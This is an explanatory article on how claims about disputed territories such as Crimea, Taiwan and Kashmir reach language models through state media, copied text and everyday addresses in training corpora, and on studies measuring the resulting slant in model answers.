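# Territorial claims in language models: how they get in, what models say, and whether it lends claims legitimacy

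## Sovereignty, recognition and the question about language models

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT, and people use them to look up facts, summarise news and fill in databases. Some of those facts concern places that more than one state claims. Russia and Ukraine both claim Crimea, a peninsula on the northern coast of the Black Sea. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir. China claims Taiwan, which has its own government. When a model writes about such a place, the name, country or description it gives often suits one claimant better than another.

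Castillo Eslava, Mougan and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty*, asked whether wording of this kind could help make a territorial claim look legitimate. They knew of no earlier study of the subject. To follow their argument, readers need a few terms from law and political theory and a rough idea of how a model generates text.

### Right, control and recognition

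The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the term's core meaning as "supreme authority within a territory". This authority is a right to command, not just the power to make people obey. In a territorial dispute, sovereignty is the legal right to govern a place, and a government can hold that right without governing there. Whoever governs or occupies the territory on a given date has de facto control. De jure status describes who holds the territory according to law or a named body's position.

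Russia has de facto control of Crimea, but the UN General Assembly's position is that the peninsula is de jure Ukrainian. Russia annexed Crimea after a referendum on 16 March 2014 and has administered it since. On 27 March the Assembly adopted resolution 68/262 by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. The voting record for the resolution, *Territorial integrity of Ukraine* (2014), lists another 24 members as not voting, so just over half of the 193 members voted in favour. The Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity within its internationally recognised borders and declared that the referendum had no validity.

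The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Calling upon States Not to Recognize Changes* (2014) records both sides' arguments. Ukraine's acting foreign minister told the Assembly that a state which had promised to respect Ukraine's borders had annexed part of the country by force. Russia's representative answered that Crimeans had exercised their right to self-determination. He added that the peninsula had been part of Russia for many years before an "arbitrary" decision transferred it to Ukraine in 1954. El Salvador's delegate said he abstained because the text did nothing to resolve the causes of the crisis, so abstaining did not amount to siding with Russia. The resolution was non-binding, and the Ukrainian minister himself said that it broke no new legal ground, but it carries weight because a hundred governments publicly stated what they take the law to be.

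Control and legal status can both change, so any statement about control needs a date. Russia and Ukraine were still in dispute over territory in October 2026, when Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) relayed a report in The Economist of a new American plan for Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. If a town changes hands after a model's training text ends, the model will keep describing the old situation unless someone gives it newer material.

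Recognition is a state's or organisation's formal acceptance of a territorial status. The Stanford entry compares it to a law against trespassing, because it protects a state's borders from outsiders. In resolution 68/262 the Assembly asked states, international organisations and specialised agencies, but not private companies, to recognise no change in Crimea's status and to avoid dealings that others might interpret as recognition. Despite everyday talk of "UN recognition", the UN has no authority to recognise a new state or government. According to its guidance on membership, only other states and governments can do that. The UN can admit members, and its organs can take positions.

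All of this concerns legal standing. Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people regard a claim as rightful, whatever its legal standing. The distinction owes much to the sociologist Max Weber, who treated legitimacy as a fact about what people believe, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). Philosophers more often use the word for whether power is actually justified. A million people could change their minds about Crimea without affecting its de jure status, and a United Nations vote could leave their opinions unchanged.

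### Where "follow international law" runs out

For Crimea, a developer could tell a model to follow the General Assembly. The same rule does not identify an owner for Kashmir, because the UN treats the region's status as open. The United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesman for the Secretary-General* (2019) says that the UN Charter and applicable Security Council resolutions govern the UN position on Jammu and Kashmir. It also recalls the Simla Agreement of 1972, in which India and Pakistan left the region's final status to be settled peacefully.

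UN cartographers have to draw borders whose status is unresolved. The United Nations' *Map of the World* (2026), dated 1 July, marks the Line of Control between the Indian and Pakistani parts with a dotted line and a note that the final status remains unresolved. For Aksai Chin and Arunachal Pradesh, which India and China dispute, the map has separate lines labelled "Indian Line" and "Chinese Line", according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Map Sparks Row Over Arunachal, Aksai Chin Claim Lines* (2026). In September 2026, Arab News reported, India insisted that a UN-backed world map show Jammu and Kashmir according to India's official map, and Pakistan replied that UN maps were the only cartographic representation of the territory's legal status. Pakistan's reply gives UN maps more legal weight than UNEP, the UN's environment programme, claims for its own. UNEP's disclaimer warns that the boundaries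 and names on its maps "do not imply official endorsement or acceptance by the United Nations".

Taiwan raises a different difficulty because governments contradict one another about its sovereignty. Beverley and Limbaugh (2025), in *Ontological Foundations of State Sovereignty*, point out that China denies it and Paraguay affirms it, so a database that stores both positions as facts contradicts itself. They propose storing each claim with its claimant and date, since "China denies that Taiwan is sovereign" and "Taiwan holds that it is sovereign" are both true and undisputed. They add that a state's recognition of itself counts for less than recognition by others. The method suits a database with room for several entries, but it helps much less with a postal address or a form that has space for one country.

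Some publishers avoid the legal question by policy. National Geographic's *General Map Policy* (2025) commits its mapmakers to de facto boundaries, meaning those that exist in fact, whether or not they are legal or accepted. A rule based on control would label Crimea differently from a rule based on the General Assembly's position. Both rules are defensible, and text collected from many publishers will contain the results of both.

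### Explicit and implicit claims

"Crimea rightfully belongs to Russia" is an explicit claim about who owns Crimea, so a reader who disagrees can see what to dispute. "The conference opens on Monday in Simferopol, Russia" makes an implicit claim, because the sentence is about a conference but its address places Crimea's main city in Russia. Replacing "Russia" with "Ukraine" would make it an implicit claim for the other side.

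Governments take implicit recognition seriously. In February 2026, Pakistan protested to Washington over an American map of India that included all of Jammu and Kashmir (Srivastava, 2026, *‘This map was illegal’*). Job titles can also imply recognition, because printing one without comment treats the office as valid. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, a language model compared Russian and Ukrainian coverage of Crimea without being told which country each set of articles came from. The Russian articles used the official title of Sergey Aksyonov, who heads the Russian administration there, while the Ukrainian ones called him head of a "puppet government".

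### How a model comes by its words

A language model learns from a training corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the internet. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training process then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually followed more probable. Repeating this across the corpus raises P(next word | words so far), the probability of each word given the words before it.

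Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 passages in which a country follows "Simferopol", 700 with Ukraine and 300 with Russia. A model that fitted those passages perfectly, and had only the city's name to go on, would give Ukraine a probability of 0.7 and Russia 0.3. Real models have much more context. If the addresses that name Russia occur mainly on Russian-language travel pages, a question in Russian about hotels may well produce "Russia", even though Ukraine is more common overall. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, found that models' answers about disputed territories vary with the language of the question. Training does not check addresses against the law. The model learns from the frequency and context of words, and an address counts for as much as an argument of the same length.

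A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model responds, teaches it to answer them. Developers give the model sample answers, collect ratings of its replies and write rules for it to follow. The developers of ChatGPT used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge answers and further training makes the preferred kinds more likely. Castillo Eslava and colleagues cite work from 2021 by Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison, who changed a model's behaviour significantly with a small hand-made dataset. Developers can therefore teach a model to call a territory disputed even where its corpus heavily favours one side, but this may not change how the model writes a hotel address there.

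In retrieval, the system searches for documents when a user asks a question and passes them to the model, which writes its answer from them. Retrieval is one form of grounding, which means tying an answer to stated sources or fixed reference data instead of what the model learned in training. Retrieval can correct an outdated account of who controls a town, but it can also bring the assumptions of the top search result into the answer.

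### Nine questions to ChatGPT

On 28 December 2022, about a month after ChatGPT's release, Castillo Eslava and colleagues asked it about Crimea, the West Bank and Transnistria, a strip of Moldova that declared independence in 1990 and governs itself. They asked what each territory is, to whom it should belong, and who has rights over it. The researchers compared the answers with UN resolutions, which they took to represent the international community's position, and with Wikipedia, as another widely used reference. They counted an answer as neutral if it took no party's side.

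| Territory | United Nations | Wikipedia | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea | For Ukraine | For Ukraine | For Ukraine |
| West Bank | For Palestine | For Palestine | For Palestine |
| Transnistria | For Moldova | For Moldova | Neutral |

The evidence for the three verdicts on ChatGPT varies greatly in strength. It is clear for Crimea, where the first answer described the peninsula as part of Ukraine, "although it is currently controlled by Russia", and the third stated that Ukraine has the right to sovereignty under international law. None of the answers contained an argument for Russia's position.

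The researchers based their West Bank verdict on the word "occupied". ChatGPT's first answer called the West Bank and Gaza "territories occupied by Israel but claimed by the Palestinians", and they took "occupied" as a denial of Israeli sovereignty. That is a fair reading of the word, which the Security Council also uses, but "claimed by" counts against it, and the remaining answers only set out opposing views. There is also a translation problem, because some of the answers use the word "Cisjordan", which the first says includes the modern state of Israel. The Spanish *Cisjordania* means the West Bank, but the English word can cover all the land west of the Jordan, so at least part of the exchange seems to have concerned a larger area than the researchers intended.

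The neutral verdict on Transnistria is also open to question. ChatGPT's answer was that no country had recognised Transnistria's independence, which left out its recognition by three breakaway entities, Abkhazia, Artsakh and South Ossetia. For Crimea, the researchers treated a similar remark about non-recognition as part of a leaning towards Ukraine.

They also noticed that the general question, "What is X?", revealed more than the direct ones. Direct questions brought out stock phrases about a "complex and controversial issue", nearly identical from one territory to the next, which the researchers attributed to post-training. The pattern fits the West Bank well but Crimea badly, since the most categorical answer about Crimea came in reply to the question about rights. The observation is still useful, because training a model to be careful when someone asks about ownership may leave its assumptions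 intact when someone asks about something else.

The paper then argues that sovereignty is shaped both by government recognition and by the perceptions ordinary people form from media, experts and reference works. Readers discount human sources such as Wikipedia, whose articles are written by people who live in particular countries and may have interests to defend. A chatbot has no visible nationality and writes short essays that appear to weigh every side. Users may therefore expect it to be fairer than any person, although its material comes from human sources and carries their slants. If so, the same sentence does more to legitimise a claim when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from an encyclopedia. The researchers cite Google Maps as a precedent, a commercial product whose borders have drawn complaints over Arunachal Pradesh and over Israel and the Palestinian territories.

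The argument is plausible, but it depends on the untested assumption that readers trust a chatbot more than an encyclopedia. The study included no readers, and the researchers called for opinion research on the point. Readers who have caught a chatbot in an error might trust it less. Where ChatGPT's answer matches Wikipedia's, as it did for Crimea, it is also hard to tell what the answer adds to a belief the reader could have picked up elsewhere. Any effect would be on perceived legitimacy, since a chatbot cannot grant legal recognition.

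The test was also very small, with nine questions put to one chatbot on one day. The researchers report no repeats, although the same model can answer the same question differently. They acknowledge that they did not compare languages. They suggest that heavy news coverage made the answers on Crimea firmer and that thin coverage left those on Transnistria neutral, but they examined no training data. Their definition of neutrality is also a problem, because it counts an answer that follows the UN on Crimea as biased. They recognise this dilemma at the end of the paper, where they find risks for a model both in neutral description and in following the international community's position. Later researchers have built larger and more systematic tests. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses matched pairs of pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian statements,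 including two pairs about Crimea.

The 2023 paper leaves a chain of cause and effect that others can test link by link. In this chain, territorial claims in the training data shape the model, survive post-training and appear in its answers, which then change what readers believe. Castillo Eslava and colleagues observed the answers and inferred the rest. The answers could also change what goes into a record, a possibility the paper did not consider. This matters for conflict monitoring, the continuous recording of violence and control of territory for aid, policy or research. An analyst who uses a model to turn news reports into event records, each with a date, a place and a country, needs a country entry for Simferopol, and a wrong entry can distort a count even if it persuades no one.

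## How territorial claims get into training text

Much of the text in training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Commercial developers rarely publish their corpora, so researchers search public ones built from the same archive. They have found territorial claims in state-funded news, in copies of that news on unrelated sites, and in ordinary addresses and registers. Propaganda networks may also be a source. The balance between competing claims also depends on what text is missing from the corpora.

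### State media

The October 2026 study *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* counted state media in two such corpora. FineWeb holds English pages from 2013 to 2025, and FineWeb-2 holds pages in other languages up to 2024. The study defines state media as any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, which includes the BBC as well as Russia's RT. The researchers started from State Media Monitor, a database that grades outlets on seven levels by funding, ownership and editorial control. They grouped the three most controlled levels as "controlled" and the other four as "independent". They used a language model to suggest a web address for each newspaper, channel or agency, checked the suggestions by hand, and extracted every page on the resulting 1,183 addresses.

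This produced 118 million articles, of which 58 million are distinct. FineWeb's makers remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on fully deduplicated text performed worse. An article that stays online for years can therefore enter the corpus many times.

In the English crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. This rise came more from a decline in independent state outlets' pages than from new propaganda. State media fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19% over the period. Together, these shares imply that controlled outlets grew from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to roughly 0.01%. The controlled share of state media jumped twice. In late 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled. The 2024 jump came after independent publishers began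 to block web crawlers and their page counts fell several-fold.

The labels are a weak point because the researchers applied State Media Monitor's 2025 grades to every year. In 2025 the database moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled, so a Voice of America report from 2013 counts as controlled. With the 2022 grades, the rise is still steep, from 33% to 82%.

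State media made up at most about 0.6% of English pages in any crawl. The researchers suggest that it may matter more than its share implies, since it is free to read and many people treat it as authoritative. They concede that its share of news pages, which they did not calculate, would be a better measure.

For a territorial dispute, the balance between claimants matters more than the total. The collection contains these numbers of state media pages for the disputes in the previous section:

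| Dispute | Claimant | English pages | Pages in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea | Russia | 8.26 million | 6.22 million |
| Crimea | Ukraine | 160,000 | 335,000 |
| Taiwan | China | 2.35 million | 419,000 |
| Taiwan | Taiwan | 105,000 | 139,000 |
| Kashmir | Pakistan | 185,000 | 2,547 |
| Kashmir | India | not in the collection | not in the collection |
| West Bank | Palestine | 29,100 | 32,600 |
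| West Bank | Israel | 12 | 10,000 |

India is missing from the table because its state media is mainly radio and television and has little presence on the web. The table also omits private newspapers, which in India or Israel may well outweigh everything a state outlet publishes.

State media makes up a far larger share of pages in languages with little web text: 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. Only 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages come from outlets labelled controlled, and the rest have no label. The language totals also don't show which government is behind the pages. Radio Free Asia, which belongs to the reclassified American agency, has also published in Uyghur, so the 17.8% may not all be Chinese. A high share does not imply propaganda. State media supplies 6.8% of Māori pages and 6.4% of Scottish Gaelic ones, all of it from independent broadcasters.

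### Russian and Ukrainian wording on Crimea

The researchers compared the two governments' outlets by using language models to extract single factual statements from 269,001 Russian and Ukrainian articles and sorting them by topic. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia" after a referendum with 96–97% support, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed the peninsula after a vote held under military pressure. Russian outlets also linked the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars, to extremism. Ukrainian outlets presented its members as legitimate representatives living under occupation.

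Some of the differences are implicit claims. In November 2018 Russia seized three Ukrainian vessels near the Kerch Strait, which separates Crimea from the Russian mainland. The Russian articles say the vessels had "illegally traversed the Russian maritime border". Where that border runs depends partly on who owns Crimea, so a sentence about ships also implies a territorial claim.

The researchers also tested which features best separate the two sets of English articles. For each article, a program chose from 19 yes-or-no questions the ones that would most reduce uncertainty about its origin. It chose "Does the article describe Crimea as part of Russia?" for 93.9% of the articles sampled, so wording about status is one of the most regular differences between the two sides.

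In English, the comparison covered 215,984 articles from Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, and Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the statements on most Crimean topics. The gap was smaller in the two countries' own languages, with 31,000 articles from Russian outlets and 17,951 from Ukrainian ones, and Ukrainian outlets supplied most of the statements about the Mejlis. The comparison excludes the rest of the English-language press, which may offset much of the imbalance.

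### Copies on other sites

Counting web addresses misses government text that someone else has copied into another page. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched for the wording itself. They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call this material "state-coordinated", meaning that the state scripted or curated it. They avoid the word "propaganda" because people can use it to attack media they oppose. Some of the scripted articles appeared in commercial newspapers as well as party ones.

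Waight and colleagues then looked for overlaps in the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, another corpus derived from Common Crawl. By comparing five-word sequences, they matched 3.1 million documents (1.64%), about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. The rate for documents about football or the weather was close to the average.

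Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the text reached the corpus through other sites, so a developer who blocked every official Chinese address would have removed about an eighth of it. The audit of 136 countries, which identified state media by web address, found it on 0.2% of Chinese pages, an eighth of the rate in CulturaX. The two studies used different corpora and definitions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that counts by address are much too low.

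Human reviewers who looked at matched pairs generally suspected copying, either from one document to the other or from a common source, but the method cannot show who copied from whom. Waight and colleagues expect that their two collections miss much of what the state coordinates, which would make 1.64% an underestimate. The evidence on territorial claims is indirect, because the study's keywords covered leaders, institutions and neutral topics but not Taiwan or the South China Sea. Official Chinese wording on Taiwan is highly standardised, so it probably spreads in the same way.

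### Addresses, registers and author affiliations

A hotel page that gives its address as "Simferopol, Russia" can add a territorial claim to training text without any government writing or copying it. Ivan Dobrovolsky, a software engineer in California, tried to count such pages for *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian*, an opinion piece in the Kyiv Independent. He writes as an advocate, calling Russian labels a "virus" and asking AI companies to filter them out. He searched C4, a corpus that Google built from Common Crawl, and found 34.1 million documents in English, Russian and Ukrainian that mention Crimea. A program then searched these for 90 phrases and patterns, among them "Republic of Crimea", the Russian administration's name for the region. (The Ukrainian name is "Autonomous Republic of Crimea".) It classed 891,522 documents, or 2.61%, as presenting Crimea as Russian.

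Dobrovolsky attributes up to 5% of these to state media and their proxies. He writes that the remaining 95.3% are everyday web services such as university registers, hotels, bank directories and weather forecasts. If so, sanctions on Russian broadcasters would do little to solve the problem.

His published data support a more modest conclusion. The same program classed 1,271,984 documents as presenting Crimea as Ukrainian, a figure the article omits. Wording that presents Crimea as Ukrainian is therefore more common in C4 than wording that presents it as Russian, and together they account for only about 6% of the documents that mention Crimea. The 95.3% also covers all the sites where he identified no tie to the Russian state, and his figures don't count hotel or weather pages separately. He published 100 randomly chosen English passages, and most are news or political commentary in which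 the phrase "reunification with Russia" recurs. A minority are from everyday pages, such as a car-hire offer, a dating profile and a mineral catalogue. Such pages may be more common in Russian, which supplied 99% of the matches.

Two reviewers checked the English passages, and another 200 in Russian and Ukrainian, without seeing the program's scores or each other's verdicts. They marked each passage as presenting Crimea as Russian, a false alarm or unclear. By their verdicts, the program's accuracy was 89.6% for English, 95% for Ukrainian and 97% for Russian.

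One reviewer's English verdicts, which comprise 87 ones, ten zeros and three unclear cases, show how generous the coding was. At least seven of the 87 say nothing in favour of present-day Russian ownership:

- Three concern the Russian Empire, which annexed Crimea in 1783 and ruled it until 1917. One is a biography of a pianist born in 1909 in "the Russian Crimea", another mentions an emigrant from "Eupatoria, Crimea, Russia", and the third dates a cathedral by the empire's union with the Crimean Khanate.
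- Two reject the claim. Protesters shout "The occupation of Crimea is Russia's disgrace", which happens to contain the words "Crimea is Russia". Another writer argues that history cannot prove that Crimea is Russian.
- Two are accidents of punctuation. In "After the occupation of Crimea, Russia began to expand its presence in Belarus", the program evidently took "Crimea, Russia" for an address, and a sentence beginning "Outside of Crimea, Russia appears" has the same flaw.

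The reviewer was not consistent about these cases. A caption reading "Crimea, Russia 1855", under a photograph from the Crimean War, received a 0.

Without the seven, this reviewer's count of correct English matches falls from 87 in 100 to 80. The total hardly changes, because only 3,607 of the 891,522 documents are in English. It depends almost entirely on the Russian passages, where the two reviewers agreed less. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa falls sharply with even a few disagreements when nearly every passage gets the same verdict, so 0.49 is less alarming than it looks. "Somewhat under 900,000" is a fair reading of the count if it means documents with Russian wording, not documents that endorse Russian ownership.

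The historical passages may still affect a model, since they link Crimea with Russia whichever century the writer meant. The model can learn from a nearby date to keep the two periods apart, but an address in a family history often has no date.

Scholarly papers carry similar labels. A pattern-matching program picked 5,151 candidates from 91,670 papers that mention Crimea and were published between 2010 and 2025. A language model reduced them to 1,611 and a manual check to 1,581, less than 2% of the original papers. The later checks were necessary because the program could misread a comma. It counted a law article as placing Crimea in Russia because the abstract contained "in its annexation of Crimea, Russia has exploited". The full count in C4 had the same problem and went through no second filter. Of the confirmed papers, 84% deal with subjects such as wine-growing, ecology and medicine,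 and 161 come from international publishers such as Elsevier, Springer and Wiley.

Dobrovolsky writes that "Republic of Crimea" did not occur in academic metadata before 2014 and was as common as the Ukrainian name by 2021. He accuses the publishers of legalising the annexation, but this charge goes beyond the evidence. A botanist employed in Yalta normally gives the institute's official name and address, which the Russian administration has decided since 2014. The label records only de facto control, but a model that learns it from a thousand papers on soil and grapes cannot infer this from them.

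### The Pravda network

Some publishers spread Russian claims on purpose. The Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, is a group of websites carrying pro-Russian news in many languages. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) traced its growth in *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) and found sections in Catalan, Galician, Basque and Welsh, and for Māori speakers in New Zealand. Other sections target thirteen African countries from Algeria to South Sudan, the breakaway region of Abkhazia, and Asian countries including Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.

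The network originated in Crimea, a disputed territory. DFRLab found the logo of Tiger Web, a digital agency there, on archived copies of the network's earliest sites. This confirmed a link that Viginum, the French government's agency for detecting foreign digital interference, had reported in 2024.

Such a network can more easily gain a share of the training text in a small language. FineWeb-2 contains about 167,000 Māori pages, so 1,700 new ones would make up 1% of the total. Reaching the same share of a single English crawl would take around two million. These estimates hold only if the pages survive the filters for duplicates and low-quality text, which tend to catch mass-produced translations.

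There is much less evidence that the network has reached training corpora than that it exists. Of the 891,522 documents in Dobrovolsky's count, 29 came from the network's sites. C4 is a poor test, though, because its English part comes from an April 2019 crawl, years before the expansion that DFRLab described. A newer corpus could contain far more. Researchers have also tested whether chatbots repeat the network's articles, but a chatbot that searches the web can repeat them even if none were in its training text.

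### What never reaches the corpus

Censorship can tilt a corpus just by removing text. Waight and colleagues point out that a state that controls its media both floods the web with its own text and removes text that might criticise it. In Crimea the removal began soon after annexation. Ermoshina's *Voices from the Island* (2023) reports that dozens of Ukrainian media organisations and independent journalists left the peninsula in 2014 and 2015 to work in exile. CIR's *Mapping the media landscape in Ukraine’s temporarily occupied territories*, written with the Ukrainian group Detector Media, describes how Russian forces in Crimea and eastern Ukraine captured transmitter towers, cut off Ukrainian news and closed outlets. Res Publica's *Russia’s Information Grip on Ukraine’s Occupied Territories* estimates that five to six million people in the occupied territories can no longer follow Ukrainian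 media.

None of these reports measured the effect on a training corpus, and it is easy to exaggerate. Journalists in exile still publish, so crawlers still collect Ukrainian reporting about Crimea. The greater loss is probably in routine local text. Schools, clinics and hotels on the peninsula now operate under Russian registration, and the pages that would once have listed "Simferopol, Ukraine" have changed or vanished. According to Ukrainian officials cited by The Kyiv Independent, the Russian administration maintains its own online presence, partly with foreign technology.

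A small language may have too little text to offset one prolific publisher. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 34 European languages on data that included 397 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, 78 billion of Russian, 27 billion of Ukrainian and 7 billion of Serbian. They repeated some of the text to increase the share of small languages, which more than doubled the Serbian portion. Repetition doesn't change the proportions within Serbian, but it gives any slant in the Serbian text more weight in the model. In FineWeb-2, one of their sources, state media supplies 7% of Serbian pages in Latin script, almost all of it from controlled outlets.

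Bergmanis and colleagues also tried to remove propaganda. They blocked blacklisted sites but still found anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted those about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, about 5% of the total. This method discards Ukrainian and neutral accounts written in Russian along with the propaganda. It would also miss a territorial claim in a hotel's address, because the page is about hotels.

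### Why frequency is not evidence of title

The quantities in this section all depend on things other than who has the right to govern. Independent publishers blocked crawlers, and controlled outlets' share of English state media rose to 93%, although no borders changed. A car-hire company that enters "Russia" once in its database can generate a page for every town in Crimea, while the General Assembly's resolution on Crimea is a single document. FineWeb keeps repeated copies of a page because models trained that way perform better.

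When title to a territory is unclear, an international court may consider evidence that one state collected taxes or kept the land register there. The court also asks who acted, when, and whether the other state protested. A corpus rarely preserves this information in a form that training can use. Extra copies of a register would not strengthen a state's case in court.

Counting also produces contradictory results. In C4, documents that present Crimea as Ukrainian outnumber those that present it as Russian by about 1.4 to 1. In FineWeb, English pages from Russian state media outnumber those from Ukrainian state media by about fifty to one. If frequency determined title, Crimea's owner would depend on the corpus, and Israel's claims in the West Bank would rest on twelve English pages.

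## Whether training text or developers' rules cause the slant

A model that calls Taiwan a province of China may have absorbed the phrase from Chinese news sites, or its developer may have trained it to answer that way. The reply looks the same in both cases. If a rule is the cause, the developer can rewrite it and repeat the post-training. Absorbed wording is hard to remove without damaging the model, according to earlier work that Waight and colleagues cite.

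Outsiders can rarely inspect the training of a commercial model, so researchers look for indirect signs of what causes a slant. Models draw most heavily on text in the language of the question, so if training text causes the slant, the same model should answer differently in Chinese and in English. If rules cause it, models from a country with strict rules should differ from foreign ones in every language, mainly on the subjects that the rules cover. Neither sign is conclusive, because developers may post-train a model more thoroughly in English than in Chinese, and a government can regulate training text as well as answers.

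### What models absorb from state media

After finding Chinese state text in a public corpus, Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in commercial models. They chose the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages. They then gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the model supplied the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, so their training data probably included those phrases.

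The researchers ran the same test on 993 phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text, because official prose is formulaic and the state phrases might have been easy to guess. The models completed the state phrases at least as often as the ordinary ones, even though the researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict. This makes it unlikely that commercial developers had kept the material out of their training data. It does not show that the phrases came directly from state outlets, or that they changed any answer.

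For evidence of an effect, the researchers trained a model themselves. They used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, meaning one whose internal numbers anyone can download and adjust. It had seen little Chinese. They continued its pretraining, the stage before post-training, on three separate sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
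- random Chinese web pages that belonged to neither group

Each version then went through standard post-training in English and answered 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. The researchers compared its answers with the original model's. When asked in Chinese, a model retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. This figure is the share of comparisons the retrained model won, not the share of its answers that praised the government, and an unchanged model would score 50%.

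Waight and colleagues found that all three sets moved the answers in the government's favour, scripted news most and random pages least. Exposure to Chinese text therefore cannot account for the whole effect, and neither can the events in the news, since the second set covered the same topics on the same dates. Post-training cannot explain the difference either, because every version had the same kind. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the version trained on 64,000 random pages answered yes, as the original model did, while the version trained on the same number of scripted news documents answered that China was a democratic country.

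The effect also spread to questions in other languages. It was largest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, which share progressively fewer characters with the simplified Chinese of the training articles. The effect of a rule about how to discuss China would not be expected to vary with shared characters, so this pattern suggests that the slant comes from the training text.

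The experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same number of articles would have on a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on so little Chinese text that 6,400 articles were a substantial addition, and they were added at the end of its pretraining instead of being mixed in with the rest of the data. Waight and colleagues say they cannot know how closely their procedure resembles a company's.

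### The same model in two languages

The researchers then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, without knowing which language each came from. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that were not about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language question about half the time, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive in Chinese.

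When a language model judged the answers, the gap was wider for larger models. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The gap persisted with questions that users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. Waight and colleagues have since replicated the language audit with newer models.

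Each comparison uses one model from one company, so the developer's nationality can't explain the slant. The slant could still come from uneven post-training, or more simply from people who write in Chinese thinking better of China's government, whether or not the state scripted their words. The Llama experiment makes this second explanation less likely to be the whole story, because scripted news had a larger effect than ordinary Chinese pages.

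The last of the six studies covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. For each country, it compared answers in that language with answers in English. Answers in the local language favoured the government more in countries with less media freedom. In countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical. The pattern held when Chinese or Spanish replaced English as the comparison. This is evidence against the idea that answers in every language favour the country where it is spoken, but press freedom is correlated with many other national differences that could affect the training text.

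ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the researchers found no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence chatbots. Government control of the media could produce the slant as a side effect.

All of these tests measured favour towards a government, not positions on borders. The 37 countries include Ukraine, India, Pakistan and Israel, but the questions did not ask who owns Crimea, Kashmir or the West Bank. Text that criticises a government can also repeat its territorial claims, as when a web page attacks the Russian government but gives its author's address as "Simferopol, Russia". A side study of vaccination schedules comes closer to testing territorial labels, because a schedule is a recorded fact rather than an opinion about a government. It suggested that health authorities' text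 also shapes what models say, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of models whose developers publish it. They compared how far English training documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as restricting migration or expanding welfare, with how far the models agreed with statements about the same policies. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. For OLMo 3, the one model with data from every stage, the correlation was already 0.92 with its main pretraining corpus and rose only to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training.

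This suggests that many political stances are in place before post-training begins, but the evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Each correlation covers only eight policies, and the pretraining corpora are so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model's stances would match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. The post-training data also leaned the same way as the corpora, and more strongly, so the study cannot show what happens when a developer trains a model to take stances that its pretraining text opposes. A country that wants its models to follow an official position on territory may create that conflict.

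### What Chinese law requires

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content "inciting separatism or undermining national unity" (translation in AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The rules don't name any territory or prescribe any wording, but China's government treats support for Taiwanese independence as separatism, so a developer has good reason to stop its model from calling Taiwan a country.

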